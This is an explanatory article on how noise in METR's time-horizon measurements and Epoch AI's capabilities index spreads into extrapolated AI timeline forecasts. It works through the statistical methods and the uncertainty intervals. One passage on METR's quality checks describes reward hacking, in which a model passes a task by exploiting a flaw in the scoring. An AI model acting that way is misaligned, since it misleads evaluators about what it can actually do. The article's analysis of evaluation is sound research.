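# How measurement noise in frontier capability estimates distorts extrapolated AI timelines

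## How do test scores become a forecast date?

An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI systems will first reach a stated level of ability, such as doing a month of a programmer's work without help. One common method is extrapolation, in which researchers measure how capable the leading models are, plot each measurement against the model's release date, fit a line through the points and extend it. The date at which the line reaches a chosen threshold is the crossing date. Measurement errors affect that date, as do decisions about which models to plot and what shape of line to fit.

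The best-known measurements of this kind come from METR, a research non-profit, which published a chart of AI models' "time horizons" in March 2025. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model is expected to complete half the time. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* describes the chart as a key reference for the International AI Safety Report, a large review of research on AI capabilities and risks. The AI Futures Project, which produced the scenario *AI 2027*, called METR's task set "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) credits the chart with helping to start the campaign for a slowdown in AI development, whose advocates include the computer scientist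 Yoshua Bengio and US Senator Bernie Sanders. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that public models are quickly getting better at the skills AI research needs, and that those skills are becoming harder to measure.

### Timing people, testing models

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) sets out the method, using 170 tasks, nearly all from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The easiest take a person a few seconds, such as picking the shell script out of four file names. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular dynamics simulation takes about 9 minutes, and writing a script that converts data from one format to another takes 56 minutes. One eight-hour task is to make a trading simulator run 30 times faster.

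To measure how long each task takes, METR hired professionals with about five years of experience on average. They worked in the same environment as the AI models, with their screens recorded, and earned bonuses for finishing and for beating other people's times. METR's own staff did the shortest tasks. There were more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times. METR averages the logarithms of the times and converts the result back, so if one person takes one hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long. The average excludes failed attempts, and on the longer tasks only 286 of 558 attempts succeeded. For 21 tasks, METR had no usable time, so researchers estimated one. METR now uses a larger suite of 228 tasks, for which Nguyen and Fithian count about four human attempts per task. They also find that 29% of these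 tasks have an expert's estimate instead of a measured time.

These people start without knowing the project. When METR gave contractors a few real issues from its own code, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained that code. A "two-hour task" therefore takes a capable newcomer two hours, but might take someone who knows the project much less.

The models attempt the same tasks inside a scaffold, a program that lets a model run commands and see their output. Kwa and colleagues ran each model about eight times per task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the current number as six. Each run counts as a success or a failure. On tasks with a graded score, METR sets a pass mark at roughly human level.

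Success becomes rarer as tasks get longer, and METR describes the decline for each model with a logistic curve:

p = σ( β · (log h − log t) )

Here p is the probability that the model completes a task, and t is the task's length, taken from the human timings. The model's 50% time horizon is h, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks lengthen. The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Logistic regression finds the h and β that best match the recorded successes and failures, with less weight on each task that belongs to a large family of similar ones. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and σ(0) is one half, so h is the task length at which the fitted probability of success is 50%.

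The same curve also gives horizons for other success rates. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes. With natural logarithms, those two horizons imply a β close to 1, which gives the model a roughly 20% chance of success on tasks of just under four hours.

A model's horizon is measured by how long tasks take people, and models usually finish them much faster. The 50% success rate at the horizon is an average across tasks, not the model's chance of success on each one. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at around a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. The formula also assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for a model by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian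 dropped that assumption, refitted the data and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains.

### From horizons to a date

The next step is a straight line. Kwa and colleagues regressed the logarithm of each model's horizon on its release date:

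log h = a + b · (release date)

The intercept a sets the level of the line, and b is its slope. A straight line on a logarithmic scale means exponential growth, with a doubling time of log 2 ÷ b. For leading models released between 2019 and early 2025, the doubling time came to 212 days. Using the 80% horizon gave 213 days, and METR (2026) got 196 days after enlarging the task suite. Nguyen and Fithian stress that release dates are not used to estimate the horizons. The method therefore doesn't force the points onto a line, and the steady exponential growth is a finding.

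With a doubling time in hand, the crossing date follows:

crossing date = start date + doubling time × log₂(threshold ÷ current horizon)

The base-2 logarithm of the threshold divided by the current horizon gives the number of doublings between them. In March 2025 METR worked an example with OpenAI's model o1, whose horizon was 39 minutes. The threshold was one month of full-time work, or 167 hours, which METR chose partly because new employees start to be useful to a company after about that long. That is 257 times o1's horizon, and log₂(257) is almost exactly 8. At 218 days each, eight doublings take 1,744 days, or 4.8 years. Since o1 came out in December 2024, the crossing date falls in the autumn of 2029.

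The example uses a doubling time of 218 days, where the main fit gave 212. The six-day difference moves the forecast date back by about seven weeks, because the doubling time is multiplied by the number of doublings still needed. The current horizon matters far less because the formula uses its logarithm. Kwa and colleagues note that if o1's true horizon were half the measured one, the forecast date for the month-long threshold would be only 0.6 years later, whereas a doubling time twice as long would delay it by 4.8 years.

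The same arithmetic can also be used to estimate the horizon on a given date. In January 2026, the forecaster Ajeya Cotra used it to forecast the horizon at the end of that year. She explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that she started from the longest horizon then measured, about five hours, and applied a little under two doublings a year, which gave somewhat less than 20 hours. She raised her median to 24 hours in case the recent trend was faster than the long-run one. Five weeks after her forecast, METR published an estimate of about 12 hours for the newest Claude model.

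### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The other widely used measure comes from the research group Epoch AI. It starts from a weakness of ordinary benchmarks, which are fixed tests with a score: each of them separates models only within a limited range of ability. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, give the case of GPT-2 and its predecessor GPT. Both would score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 is clearly the more capable. At the other end, strong models all come close to full marks on an easy test. To follow progress over many years one has to join the tests together, and the index does this with the formula

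score(m, b) = σ( α_b · (C_m − D_b) )

where C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b sets how quickly scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

The fit estimates capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from a large table of scores. It works like item response theory, which examiners use to estimate the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of questions at the same time. Tests can be placed on the same scale when some models have taken more than one of them. If models A and B took an easy test, and models B and C took a hard one, then B's two results show how much harder the second test is, and A and C can be compared without having taken a test in common. The original fit used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Ho and colleagues left out any model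 with results on three benchmarks or fewer, because such models do little to link the tests.

The algebra behind Epoch AI's index is close to METR's, but METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes people, while Epoch infers a benchmark's difficulty from the models' results. The index can therefore include many kinds of test that nobody has timed, but its units have no meaning on their own. Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. These two models therefore have no error bars, and every other model's interval describes its position relative to them.

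The index and the time horizon agree fairly well, with a linear fit on index scores explaining 85% of the variation in log time horizons. When the index launched, Epoch AI estimated that the horizon doubled with roughly every 5 points. Each point therefore behaves like a fixed fraction of a doubling, so the time until the trend crosses a threshold is the points remaining divided by the points gained per year, with no logarithm needed. Using data from 1 September 2026, Epoch AI fitted a line that rises 14 points a year and reaches about 170 at the start of 2027.

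Anthropic also keeps its own version of the index for its safety evaluations, with internal benchmarks added, according to the notes *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) drew a date from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). He summarized the METR report as showing that the scores of Anthropic's models on the index had risen about twice as fast since October 2025 as before. He wrote that a naive extrapolation might put full recursive self-improvement (AI that builds better AI) less than a year away.

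### Where error enters

Error can get into a crossing date through the points, the choice of points, and the curve.

Every point on these charts is an estimate that depends on which tasks happened to be in the suite, how the model's handful of runs turned out, and how long a few people took to do the tasks. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) observes that the standard analysis treats each task's human time as exactly known, even where nobody finished the task and the time is a guess. The error bars are wide, and they are widest for the newest models, which forecasters start from.

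Then someone decides which models to include in the trend. METR cannot test every model, and it warns readers against treating its list as a complete record of the most capable ones. In the summer of 2026, the list had no time horizon for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. Epoch scores far more models but fits its trend only to those that scored higher than every earlier model when they came out, currently 13 models.

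Forecasters also have to choose which curve to fit. In 2025 METR compared its exponential trend with a linear and a hyperbolic one, and the exponential fitted best. It rejects an S-shaped curve because growth has shown no sign of slowing, and because small differences in early data would produce very different plateaus. But a good fit to past data doesn't determine the shape of future growth. Kwa and colleagues themselves point out that an AI able to do every task human experts can do would have an infinite horizon. If such a system ever arrives, the horizon must at some point have grown faster than any exponential.

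Points would scatter around even the right curve because of measurement noise and process noise. Measurement noise is the gap between a model's estimated capability and its true capability on the kind of task being tested. A model will appear too high on the graph if it happens to suit the particular tasks in the test suite or has a lucky set of runs. Process noise is real, lasting irregularity in progress itself, such as a new training method that improves one model and all its successors.

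Measurement noise and a lasting jump in capability look the same on a chart, but they call for different forecasts. Suppose the newest model has twice the time horizon that the fitted line gives for its release date. If the excess is noise, the forecaster should start from the line and leave the crossing date unchanged. If it is a lasting jump, the forecaster should start from the model's measured horizon, which moves the crossing date one doubling time earlier, or 212 days at METR's 2025 rate. The forecaster can tell which it is by testing the model on new tasks or measuring later models, but not from a single measurement.

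Epoch AI's published band for the next record-setting model shows how hard it is to separate measurement noise from real differences between models. To capture uncertainty in the scores, Epoch refits the trend on 500 bootstrap samples, which are versions of the index recomputed from randomly redrawn data. It then adds the scatter of the models around each fitted line, but that scatter already contains some measurement noise, so the band mixes the two. For 1 January 2027, the 90% interval runs from 166 to 176 points, a width equal to nearly nine months of progress at the current rate. The method also treats each model's deviation from the line as unrelated to the next one's. If jumps in capability lasted, they would accumulate, and the real uncertainty would grow faster with forecast distance than the band does.

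## How uncertain is one model's capability estimate?

METR publishes a 95% confidence interval with each time horizon estimate. For most models the interval runs from about half to about twice the estimate, and for the strongest models it is far wider. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, has an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, and Cotra gives its interval as 5.3 to 66 hours.

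METR computes the intervals with a bootstrap. A program draws task families at random, allowing repeats, then draws tasks from those families and model runs from those tasks. It refits the success curve to the redrawn data and repeats the process thousands of times. The interval contains the middle 95% of the resulting horizons. It accounts for chance in which tasks METR had and how the runs turned out, but not for errors in the human times or the choice of success curve.

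In a January 2026 note on the limits of its method, METR asks readers to take the error bars literally. It had estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The note's author, who also helped write the original paper, had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. Comparisons between two models are somewhat more precise, because models tend to succeed and fail at the same tasks, but the author still sees little point in asking whether a new model is 10% or 20% ahead of the last one.

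### Few tasks near the frontier

METR's first suite had only 14 tasks that took people between one and four hours, and most leading models of 2025 had horizons in or near that range. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded in about 60% of its attempts at tasks of one to two hours and in none at tasks of two to four hours. The longer group had six tasks, most of them cybersecurity contests, so the model's 59-minute horizon partly reflects how it performed on that kind of problem.

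Textbook theory gives a rough idea of the error that results. Suppose the steepness β of the success curve is already known, and each task counts as one independent result. Then

standard error of log h ≈ 1 / ( β · √( Σ p(1 − p) ) )

where p is the model's chance of completing a task and the sum runs over all the tasks. The product p(1 − p) is largest when p is one half, and close to zero when the model almost always succeeds or almost always fails. Most of the information therefore comes from tasks near the model's horizon. With β equal to 1, fourteen tasks at even odds give a standard error of 0.53, which makes the 95% interval a factor of 2.9 in each direction. The rest of the suite adds some information, so METR's usual factor of two is about what one would expect.

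On the same assumptions, completing one more of the 14 tasks lengthens the estimated horizon by about a third. The effect can be larger for newer models. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, quotes METR's Joel Becker, who said that adding or removing a single task could turn an estimate of 14.5 hours for Opus 4.6 into 8 or 20. (The 14.5 hours is probably METR's figure from before it corrected its software in March.)

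METR runs each model several times on each task, but the calculation counts each task only once because repeated runs mostly agree. If a model had an even chance of success on every run, six runs would all agree on only 3% of tasks, but GPT-5's runs all agreed on about two-thirds of the tasks near its horizon. Across the whole dataset, Nguyen and Fithian found that all runs agreed for 83% of model-task pairs, compared with about 60% if the runs were independent. More runs would therefore narrow the interval only a little, so METR needs more tasks.

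Runs agree largely because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian estimated the difficulty of every task from the results of 26 AI models and concluded that human time predicts difficulty well across the whole suite. But they count a predictor as good if it explains roughly half or more of the variance in difficulty, so tasks of equal length can still be easy or hard. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a Bayesian re-analysis, also finds large differences in difficulty between tasks of the same length.

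In a March 2026 note on its statistical model, METR identifies the choice of tasks as the main source of uncertainty, often contributing a factor of two in both directions. About 230 tasks must cover lengths from one second to more than 20 hours, and they vary in topic and in how tidy the problem is. The type of task that happens to be common at a given length strongly influences the estimates for models whose horizons are close to that length.

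The bootstrap only resamples tasks that METR already has, so the interval doesn't cover other kinds of work. When METR applied the method to other domains, it found similar horizons for mathematics but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use. METR also mostly builds tasks that current models fail but might manage in a year or two. It acknowledged in its January note that this could introduce selection bias, even though the designers try to be equally fair to people and models.

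### Agent software and public tasks

A model's score also depends on the software used to run the test. In January 2026 METR replaced its own system, Vivaria, with Inspect, an open-source system from the UK AI Security Institute. METR tested five models on the same tasks under both. The time horizon of Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 122 to 164 minutes, while o3 fell from 94 to 78 minutes and GPT-4o from 9.2 to 6.0. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.5 changed by 7% or less.

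Only o3 and GPT-4o had a statistically significant difference in task scores between the two systems, which suggests that Vivaria's prompts and tools suited them slightly better. Sonnet 4.5's gain of a third could be chance variation between runs. Three models that METR tested on its enlarged suite had nearly the same horizons under both systems. Software and chance can thus change one estimate by up to about a third, which is less than the uncertainty from the choice of tasks.

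METR tries to limit such errors before it publishes an estimate. It first tests the agent software on a small separate set of tasks, where it can fix failures unrelated to the model's ability. After the main runs, staff check whether the model had a large enough token budget. They also look for reward hacking, in which a model gets a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. Several people review the suspicious runs and decide whether to rescore them, so the estimate depends partly on human judgment.

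If a public task or its solution was in a model's training data, the model's success may reflect memory more than skill. Statements and solutions are public for about 15% of the tasks in METR's current suite, including all five from RE-Bench, a set of long machine-learning research problems. In its March note, METR recalculated every horizon using only the private tasks. Most changed by 5–10%, some up and some down, but Opus 4.6's horizon fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

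Almost all of that fall came from RE-Bench. On four of those tasks, Opus 4.5 had succeeded in 0%, 25%, 25% and 50% of its runs, and Opus 4.6 in 100%, 100%, 86% and 100%. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks, and METR ran simple checks and found no sign that the model had memorized them. The RE-Bench tasks are also optimization problems, which Opus 4.6 is unusually good at in general. METR therefore regards the scores as legitimate and the 40% fall as an example of how much a few tasks can matter.

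Nathan Witkin, writing in Transformer, considers contamination a larger problem. He matched 35 of the first suite's task families to METR's published risk ratings and found that 11 had public solutions and another 10 had public task descriptions. These counts show how many families could have leaked, but not how much leaks raised the scores. The private-only results are better evidence of that, and they show a small effect for most models.

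### Why the intervals stretch near the ceiling

GPT-5's original interval ran from 68 to 281 minutes around an estimate of 138 minutes, almost exactly a factor of two in each direction. The interval for Opus 4.6 extends a factor of 2.3 below the estimate and a factor of 5.5 above it.

The upper end of the interval rises because only tasks that the model fails can limit the horizon estimate from above. METR's suite has no task longer than 30 hours, and Opus 4.6 completed some of the hardest. Some bootstrap draws happen to leave out several of its failures, and the fitted curve then declines so slowly that it reaches 50% only far beyond the longest task. The interval can therefore extend to 66 hours. Draws that leave out successes lower the estimate much less, because the suite still contains many shorter tasks that Opus 4.6 usually completes.

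The shape of the model's success curve adds to the uncertainty. METR estimates the 80% horizon of Opus 4.6 at about 1 hour 10 minutes, roughly a tenth of its 50% horizon. This implies a β of about 0.6, compared with nearly 1 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In the standard error formula, the lower β alone increases the error by two-thirds.

On most benchmarks, scores bunch together as models approach the ceiling, whereas time horizons spread out. Lee gives the example of MMLU, a general-knowledge test on which leading models have all scored between 88% and 93% since 2024. About 6.5% of its questions contain errors, so a model can't score much higher by answering correctly.

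When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current suite. Opus 4.6's estimate is below that limit, but most of its interval is above it. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) had already described the suite as nearly saturated, only a month after METR more than doubled the number of tasks of eight hours or longer.

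The remedy is to add longer tasks, but timing people on them is expensive. METR pays its human testers at least $50 an hour, so Lee calculates that one attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and METR would have to find programmers with time to do it. The November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues adds much longer tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

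### How the success curve changes the estimate

Because there are few long tasks to constrain the estimate for a strong model, it depends partly on the model's results on short ones. A logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but models occasionally fail them. Logistic regression penalizes each result by the negative logarithm of the probability the curve gave it, so the penalty for a failure with a predicted chance of one in a thousand is about ten times the penalty for one with a chance of one in two. To reduce that penalty, the best-fitting curve becomes shallower, and a shallower curve falls to 50% success at a longer task length.

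METR demonstrated this by counting all of Opus 4.6's attempts at tasks under 15 minutes as successes. The altered record was strictly better than the real one, but the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours. No other model's 50% horizon fell substantially, probably because none was as close to the ceiling.

A mistake that METR corrected on 3 March 2026 had a similar effect. For each model, its software had been choosing h and β to maximize

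C · (log-likelihood) − β², with C = 10

The log-likelihood measures how well the curve matches the results. The β² term is a regularization penalty, which discourages extreme fits. It made every curve slightly too shallow, which lengthened the 50% horizons of strong models and shortened those of weak ones. METR has since set C to 100,000, so the penalty no longer has any practical effect. The correction cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and changed those of earlier models less.

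METR then tried eleven other ways of fitting the success rates. One gave every model's curve the same steepness. Another capped the chance of success at 99.5%, on the grounds that even people fail trivial tasks once in every 100 or 200 attempts. Others replaced the logistic with a Cauchy curve, which allows many more failures on easy tasks, or with a Weibull curve from survival analysis, with task failure in place of death. Some minimized squared errors, so a single surprising failure counted for less, and some used local averages or flexible curves with no fixed formula.

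For Opus 4.6, the 50% horizons from these methods differ by a factor of about 1.5, and the 80% horizons by a factor of two. Reasonable alternatives lower recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%.

To compare the methods, METR predicted the results on each task family from the results on the others. The logistic curve with a shared steepness predicted best, though several others, including METR's standard curve, did almost as well. Nguyen and Fithian also found that sharing the steepness improved predictions on 11 of their 12 measures. METR's figures imply that the shared-steepness curve puts Opus 4.6 at about 8 hours 20 minutes, 30% below the published estimate. That is a good reason to think 12 hours is too high, but the differences in accuracy are too small to settle which curve is right.

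The two-parameter success curve also can't fit high and low success rates separately. If a model improves on tasks it rarely completes, the whole curve can become shallower, which can shorten the model's 80% horizon. According to METR's January note, the current data can't support estimates of horizons at 99% reliability. Those estimates would need around 300 varied tasks in each range of lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty.

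### Errors in the human times

Errors in the recorded task lengths carry over into every horizon. In January 2026, METR had usable human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and used estimates for the other 26.

METR's March note measures how far off the recorded lengths are likely to be. METR compared people's times with one another on tasks that several people had completed. For guessed lengths, it compared researchers' estimates with the times people later took on the same tasks. About 80% of individual attempts were within a factor of three of the true length, and about 80% of the guesses were within a factor of four. METR's noise figures imply that averaging four successful attempts would bring 80% of lengths within a factor of about 1.65.

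Some conventions shift the estimated task lengths in one direction. METR leaves out failed attempts because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty. Treating those failures as evidence of a longer task would raise the estimates, and ErnestScribbler found that doing so raised horizons by 28–47%. Using ordinary averages instead of geometric means would add about 25%. Witkin suspects that the estimates are already too high, since METR paid people by the hour and gave the speed bonus only to the fastest. He also cites METR's review of 50 recordings, which found that on short tasks people spent 25–75% of their time reading instructions or working out how to submit.

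Random errors create a separate problem, because the longest recorded lengths tend to be overestimates. When a suite has many more short tasks than long ones, the short tasks mistakenly recorded as long can outnumber the tasks that really are long. For example, a suite might have 20 tasks that really take four hours and two that really take 16, with all the lengths guessed. If 80% of guesses are within a factor of four, about 10% are more than four times too high. About two of the four-hour tasks and one of the 16-hour tasks will then be recorded as longer than 16 hours, so about two-thirds of the tasks recorded above 16 hours would take only four.

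A strong model that completes tasks whose recorded lengths are too long gets credit for more than it did, which lengthens its 50% horizon. The 80% horizon tends to be too short because some hard tasks have recorded lengths that are too short, so a model's failures on them look like failures on easy tasks.

As a simple check, METR recorded every task longer than eight hours as exactly eight. Recent models' 50% horizons fell by 10–15%, and some remained above eight hours. Greatly overestimated lengths for the longest tasks therefore can't account for the long horizons. But the cap doesn't correct errors below eight hours, such as a two-hour task recorded as six, so the total effect of the errors could be larger.

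### Estimating the effect of noise with SIMEX

METR's other check uses a statistical method called SIMEX, short for "simulate and extrapolate". METR can't remove the unknown errors in the task lengths, but it can add more errors and measure how a model's estimated horizon changes. If the horizon lengthens steadily as noise is added, METR can extend the trend backward to estimate the horizon with no noise.

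METR first assumed that the noise already in the task lengths has a variance, on a logarithmic scale, of 0.78²/n for a task with n successful human attempts and 1.05² for a task with a guessed length. It assumed no noise for the shortest tasks, which hardly affect the results. It then chose a noise level λ, where λ = 1 means adding as much variance as the data already have. For each level, METR made 200 copies of the dataset, multiplied the task lengths in each copy by random factors with the variance set by λ, and refitted the horizons.

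Next, METR fitted a curve to the results:

horizon with added noise ÷ observed horizon = e^(kλ)

Here k measures how quickly the horizon grows as noise increases. Variances of independent errors add up, so the noisy copies contain 1 + λ times the original variance. This is zero when λ = −1, and putting that value into the equation gives

noise-free horizon = observed horizon × e^(−k)

With the standard curve, the corrected estimate for Opus 4.6 was 7 hours 38 minutes, 36% below the observed 11 hours 59 minutes. That corresponds to a k of about 0.45, so each additional unit of noise lengthens the estimate by about 57%. METR repeated the correction with other curves and with private tasks alone. The percentages below compare each corrected estimate with the uncorrected estimate for the same curve and tasks.

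| Success curve | All tasks | Private tasks only |
|---|---|---|
| Standard logistic | 7 h 38 min (−36%) | 5 h 20 min (−26%) |
| Logistic with success capped at 99.5% | 7 h 4 min (−37%) | 5 h 9 min (−26%) |
| Logistic with shared steepness | 7 h 51 min (−6%) | 5 h 36 min (−3%) |
| Weibull | 6 h 49 min (−39%) | 5 h 13 min (−30%) |

The corrected estimates are much closer together than the original ones. With all tasks included, the curve with shared steepness started 25–30% lower than the others and barely moved, while the others fell close to its level. The 50% horizons of models before Opus 4.5 changed little. This fits the January note's finding that random errors in human times made little difference in the original paper, when leading models were further from the ceiling.

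METR summarizes the effect on Opus 4.6 as a reduction of roughly 25–40% under the standard curve, but warns readers not to rely on that range. The simulations only added noise, so METR had to extrapolate their trend to data with less noise than the original. Individual simulations also varied enormously, with a 95% range from no change to a 150% increase when METR added about as much noise as the data already contained. The amount and form of the original noise are uncertain too. With one of the flexible curves, the method sometimes failed because the fitted success rate never fell to 50%. METR can't rule out a reduction anywhere between zero and 60%.

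SIMEX also assumes the errors are random and independent. If researchers consistently guess too high for long tasks, adding random noise won't reveal the bias.

### Do the alternatives stay inside the intervals?

In response to these concerns, METR says that reasonable changes to the analysis generally leave its estimates inside the published intervals. For Opus 4.6, this is true of each change on its own. Using private tasks, sharing the steepness across models, or correcting for noise gives an estimate between seven and nine hours, well above the lower limit of 5.3 hours. But when the private tasks and the noise correction are combined, two of the four curves give estimates slightly below that limit, at 5 hours 9 minutes and 5 hours 13 minutes.

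Nguyen and Fithian found clearer exceptions among older models. When they let task difficulty rise unevenly with human time, the estimates for some models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes moved outside METR's original 95% intervals. The assumptions behind the curve can therefore affect the estimates even for models far from the ceiling.

The interval for Opus 4.6 is also so wide that quite different estimates can fall inside it. It describes random errors, which could raise or lower the estimate, while nearly all of METR's alternative analyses lower the 50% horizon of the strongest models it measured. A forecaster who starts from 12 hours is therefore using a number near the top of the range that the different analyses support. In its January note, METR puts less weight on any single horizon than on the slope of the long-run trend, which spans several orders of magnitude and so can hold despite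 sizable errors in individual points.

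## How far does that uncertainty move the forecast date?

Suppose Claude Opus 4.6's true time horizon is 7 hours rather than the published 12. If horizons double every 131 days, which is METR's January 2026 estimate for models since 2023, a forecaster who started from 12 hours has set the crossing date about three and a half months too early, a small shift for such a large error. A mistake about the doubling time can move the date much further, because it recurs with every doubling still to come.

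### Errors in level and errors in slope

If every measured horizon is wrong by the same factor k, the slope is unaffected and the crossing date moves by

doubling time × log₂(k)

The threshold doesn't appear in this formula, so the shift is the same for a near threshold as for a distant one. If instead the doubling time is wrong by some number of days, the date moves by

error in doubling time × number of doublings remaining

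In METR's o1 example, with a threshold of one month, halving the horizon delayed the forecast date by 0.6 years, and doubling the doubling time delayed it by 4.8 years. With a threshold of one working year (2,000 hours), which is 11.6 doublings away, the first delay would still be 0.6 years, but the second would grow to 6.9 years.

The two errors in this comparison aren't equally likely, though. Estimates of a single horizon are commonly off by a factor of two, but the doubling time is known more precisely. In the version of their paper that includes OpenAI's o3, Kwa and colleagues put it at 207 days, with a 95% interval from 166 to 240 days, or about 19% either way. Over o1's eight doublings, a 19% error moves the forecast date by 0.9 years, not much more than the 0.6 years from halving the horizon.

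Level errors also shift the forecast date less when progress is faster. METR's 2025 research summary, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, estimates that a tenfold error in all the measurements would change the arrival date by only about two years, because tenfold is 3.3 doublings and each took about seven months. The Bayesian re-analysis *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, whose full title calls METR's 80% horizons "an order of magnitude off", puts the doubling time in METR's newer data at about four months. At that rate, a tenfold correction would move the date by about 13 months.

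METR was willing to say only that horizons double between one and four times a year. At those rates, eight doublings would take two to eight years.

### The variance of a fitted slope

Standard regression theory gives the error in a slope. Let x be a model's release date in years and y the base-2 logarithm of its horizon, so that the slope b is in doublings per year. With x̄ and ȳ as the averages, least squares gives

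b = Σ (x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / S, where S = Σ (x − x̄)²

If each point has an independent error with standard deviation σ, then

variance of b = σ² / S

S grows with the number of models and with the square of the time they span. Doubling the number of models over the same period reduces the slope's standard error by roughly 25% to 30%, while spreading the original number over twice the period halves it.

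If six models are released at 0, 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2 years, their average release date is 1 year and S is 2.8. If σ is 0.7 doublings, a model's measured horizon will usually lie between about 40% and 260% of the value on the true line. The slope's standard error is then 0.7 / √2.8, or 0.42 doublings a year. If the true and fitted slopes are both 3 doublings a year, the 95% interval for the slope runs from 2.2 to 3.8.

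### Fieller's interval for a crossing date

If the threshold is 5 doublings above the fitted line at the last model, and the line rises 3 doublings per year, the central estimate of the crossing date is 5 / 3, or 1.7 years after that model. An interval around that estimate has to allow for errors in both the level and the slope of the line. The usual solution is Fieller's method, which tests every possible crossing date and keeps those consistent with the data.

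The fitted line is most certain at the average release date and becomes less certain with distance from it. At a distance of d years, its standard error is

σ · √( 1/n + d² / S )

where n is the number of models. The first term under the root comes from the level and the second from the slope. Let H be the threshold's height above the line at the average date, here 3 + 5 = 8 doublings. A date stays in the 95% interval if the gap between threshold and line is at most 1.96 standard errors:

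| H − b·d | ≤ 1.96 · σ · √( 1/n + d² / S )

Squaring both sides gives a quadratic equation, whose two solutions are the ends of the interval. With the numbers above it becomes

8.33 d² − 48 d + 63.69 = 0

The solutions are d = 2.07 and d = 3.69. The last model came out one year after the average date, so the interval runs from about 1.1 to 2.7 years after that model. The early end is 0.6 years before the central date, and the late end is one year after it.

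The interval is lopsided because the fitted line becomes less certain further into the future. Its standard error is 0.9 doublings at the early end of the interval and 1.6 at the late end, so late dates are harder to rule out than early ones. Dividing by the rate of progress to get the date skews the interval in the same direction. If progress is one doubling a year faster than the fitted rate, the crossing comes eight months sooner, but if it is one doubling a year slower, the crossing comes 16 months later. The common symmetric approximation gives an interval of 0.9 to 2.4 years, which is too early at both ends.

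Almost all of this uncertainty comes from the slope. The error in the slope moves the forecast date by about four and a half months, and the error in the line's level at the average date moves it by about five weeks. The table shows the effect of changing one feature of the example at a time.

| Version of the example | Central date (years after last model) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 1.7 | 1.1 to 2.7 |
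| Twelve models over two years | 1.7 | 1.2 to 2.4 |
| Six models over four years | 1.7 | 1.2 to 2.3 |
| Six models over one year | 1.7 | 0.9 to 4.3 |
| Threshold 10 doublings above the line | 3.3 | 2.4 to 5.0 |
| σ estimated from the six points | 1.7 | 0.9 to 3.4 |

The last row is closer to what forecasters face, since they rarely know σ in advance. When they estimate it from only six points, the multiplier rises from 1.96 to 2.78, even if the estimate is exactly 0.7.

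With a short enough record, the interval for the forecast date has no upper end. If the six models had come out within about six months, the 95% interval for the slope would include zero, so the forecaster couldn't rule out that the line never reaches the threshold. All of these intervals assume that progress follows a straight line on the logarithmic scale and that each model's deviation from that line is unrelated to the next one's.

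### Errors that all models share

In METR's data, much of the error isn't independent. Write each model's error as c + e, where c is common to all the models and e is the model's own. The error in the slope is then

Σ (x − x̄)(c + e) / S = Σ (x − x̄) e / S

The common part of the error doesn't affect the slope, because the deviations from the average date add up to zero. It still shifts the whole line up or down, which moves the crossing date by a fixed amount. For example, using arithmetic instead of geometric means of people's times would lengthen horizons by about 25%. If every model's horizon grew by that same percentage, the crossing date would come six weeks earlier at 131 days per doubling.

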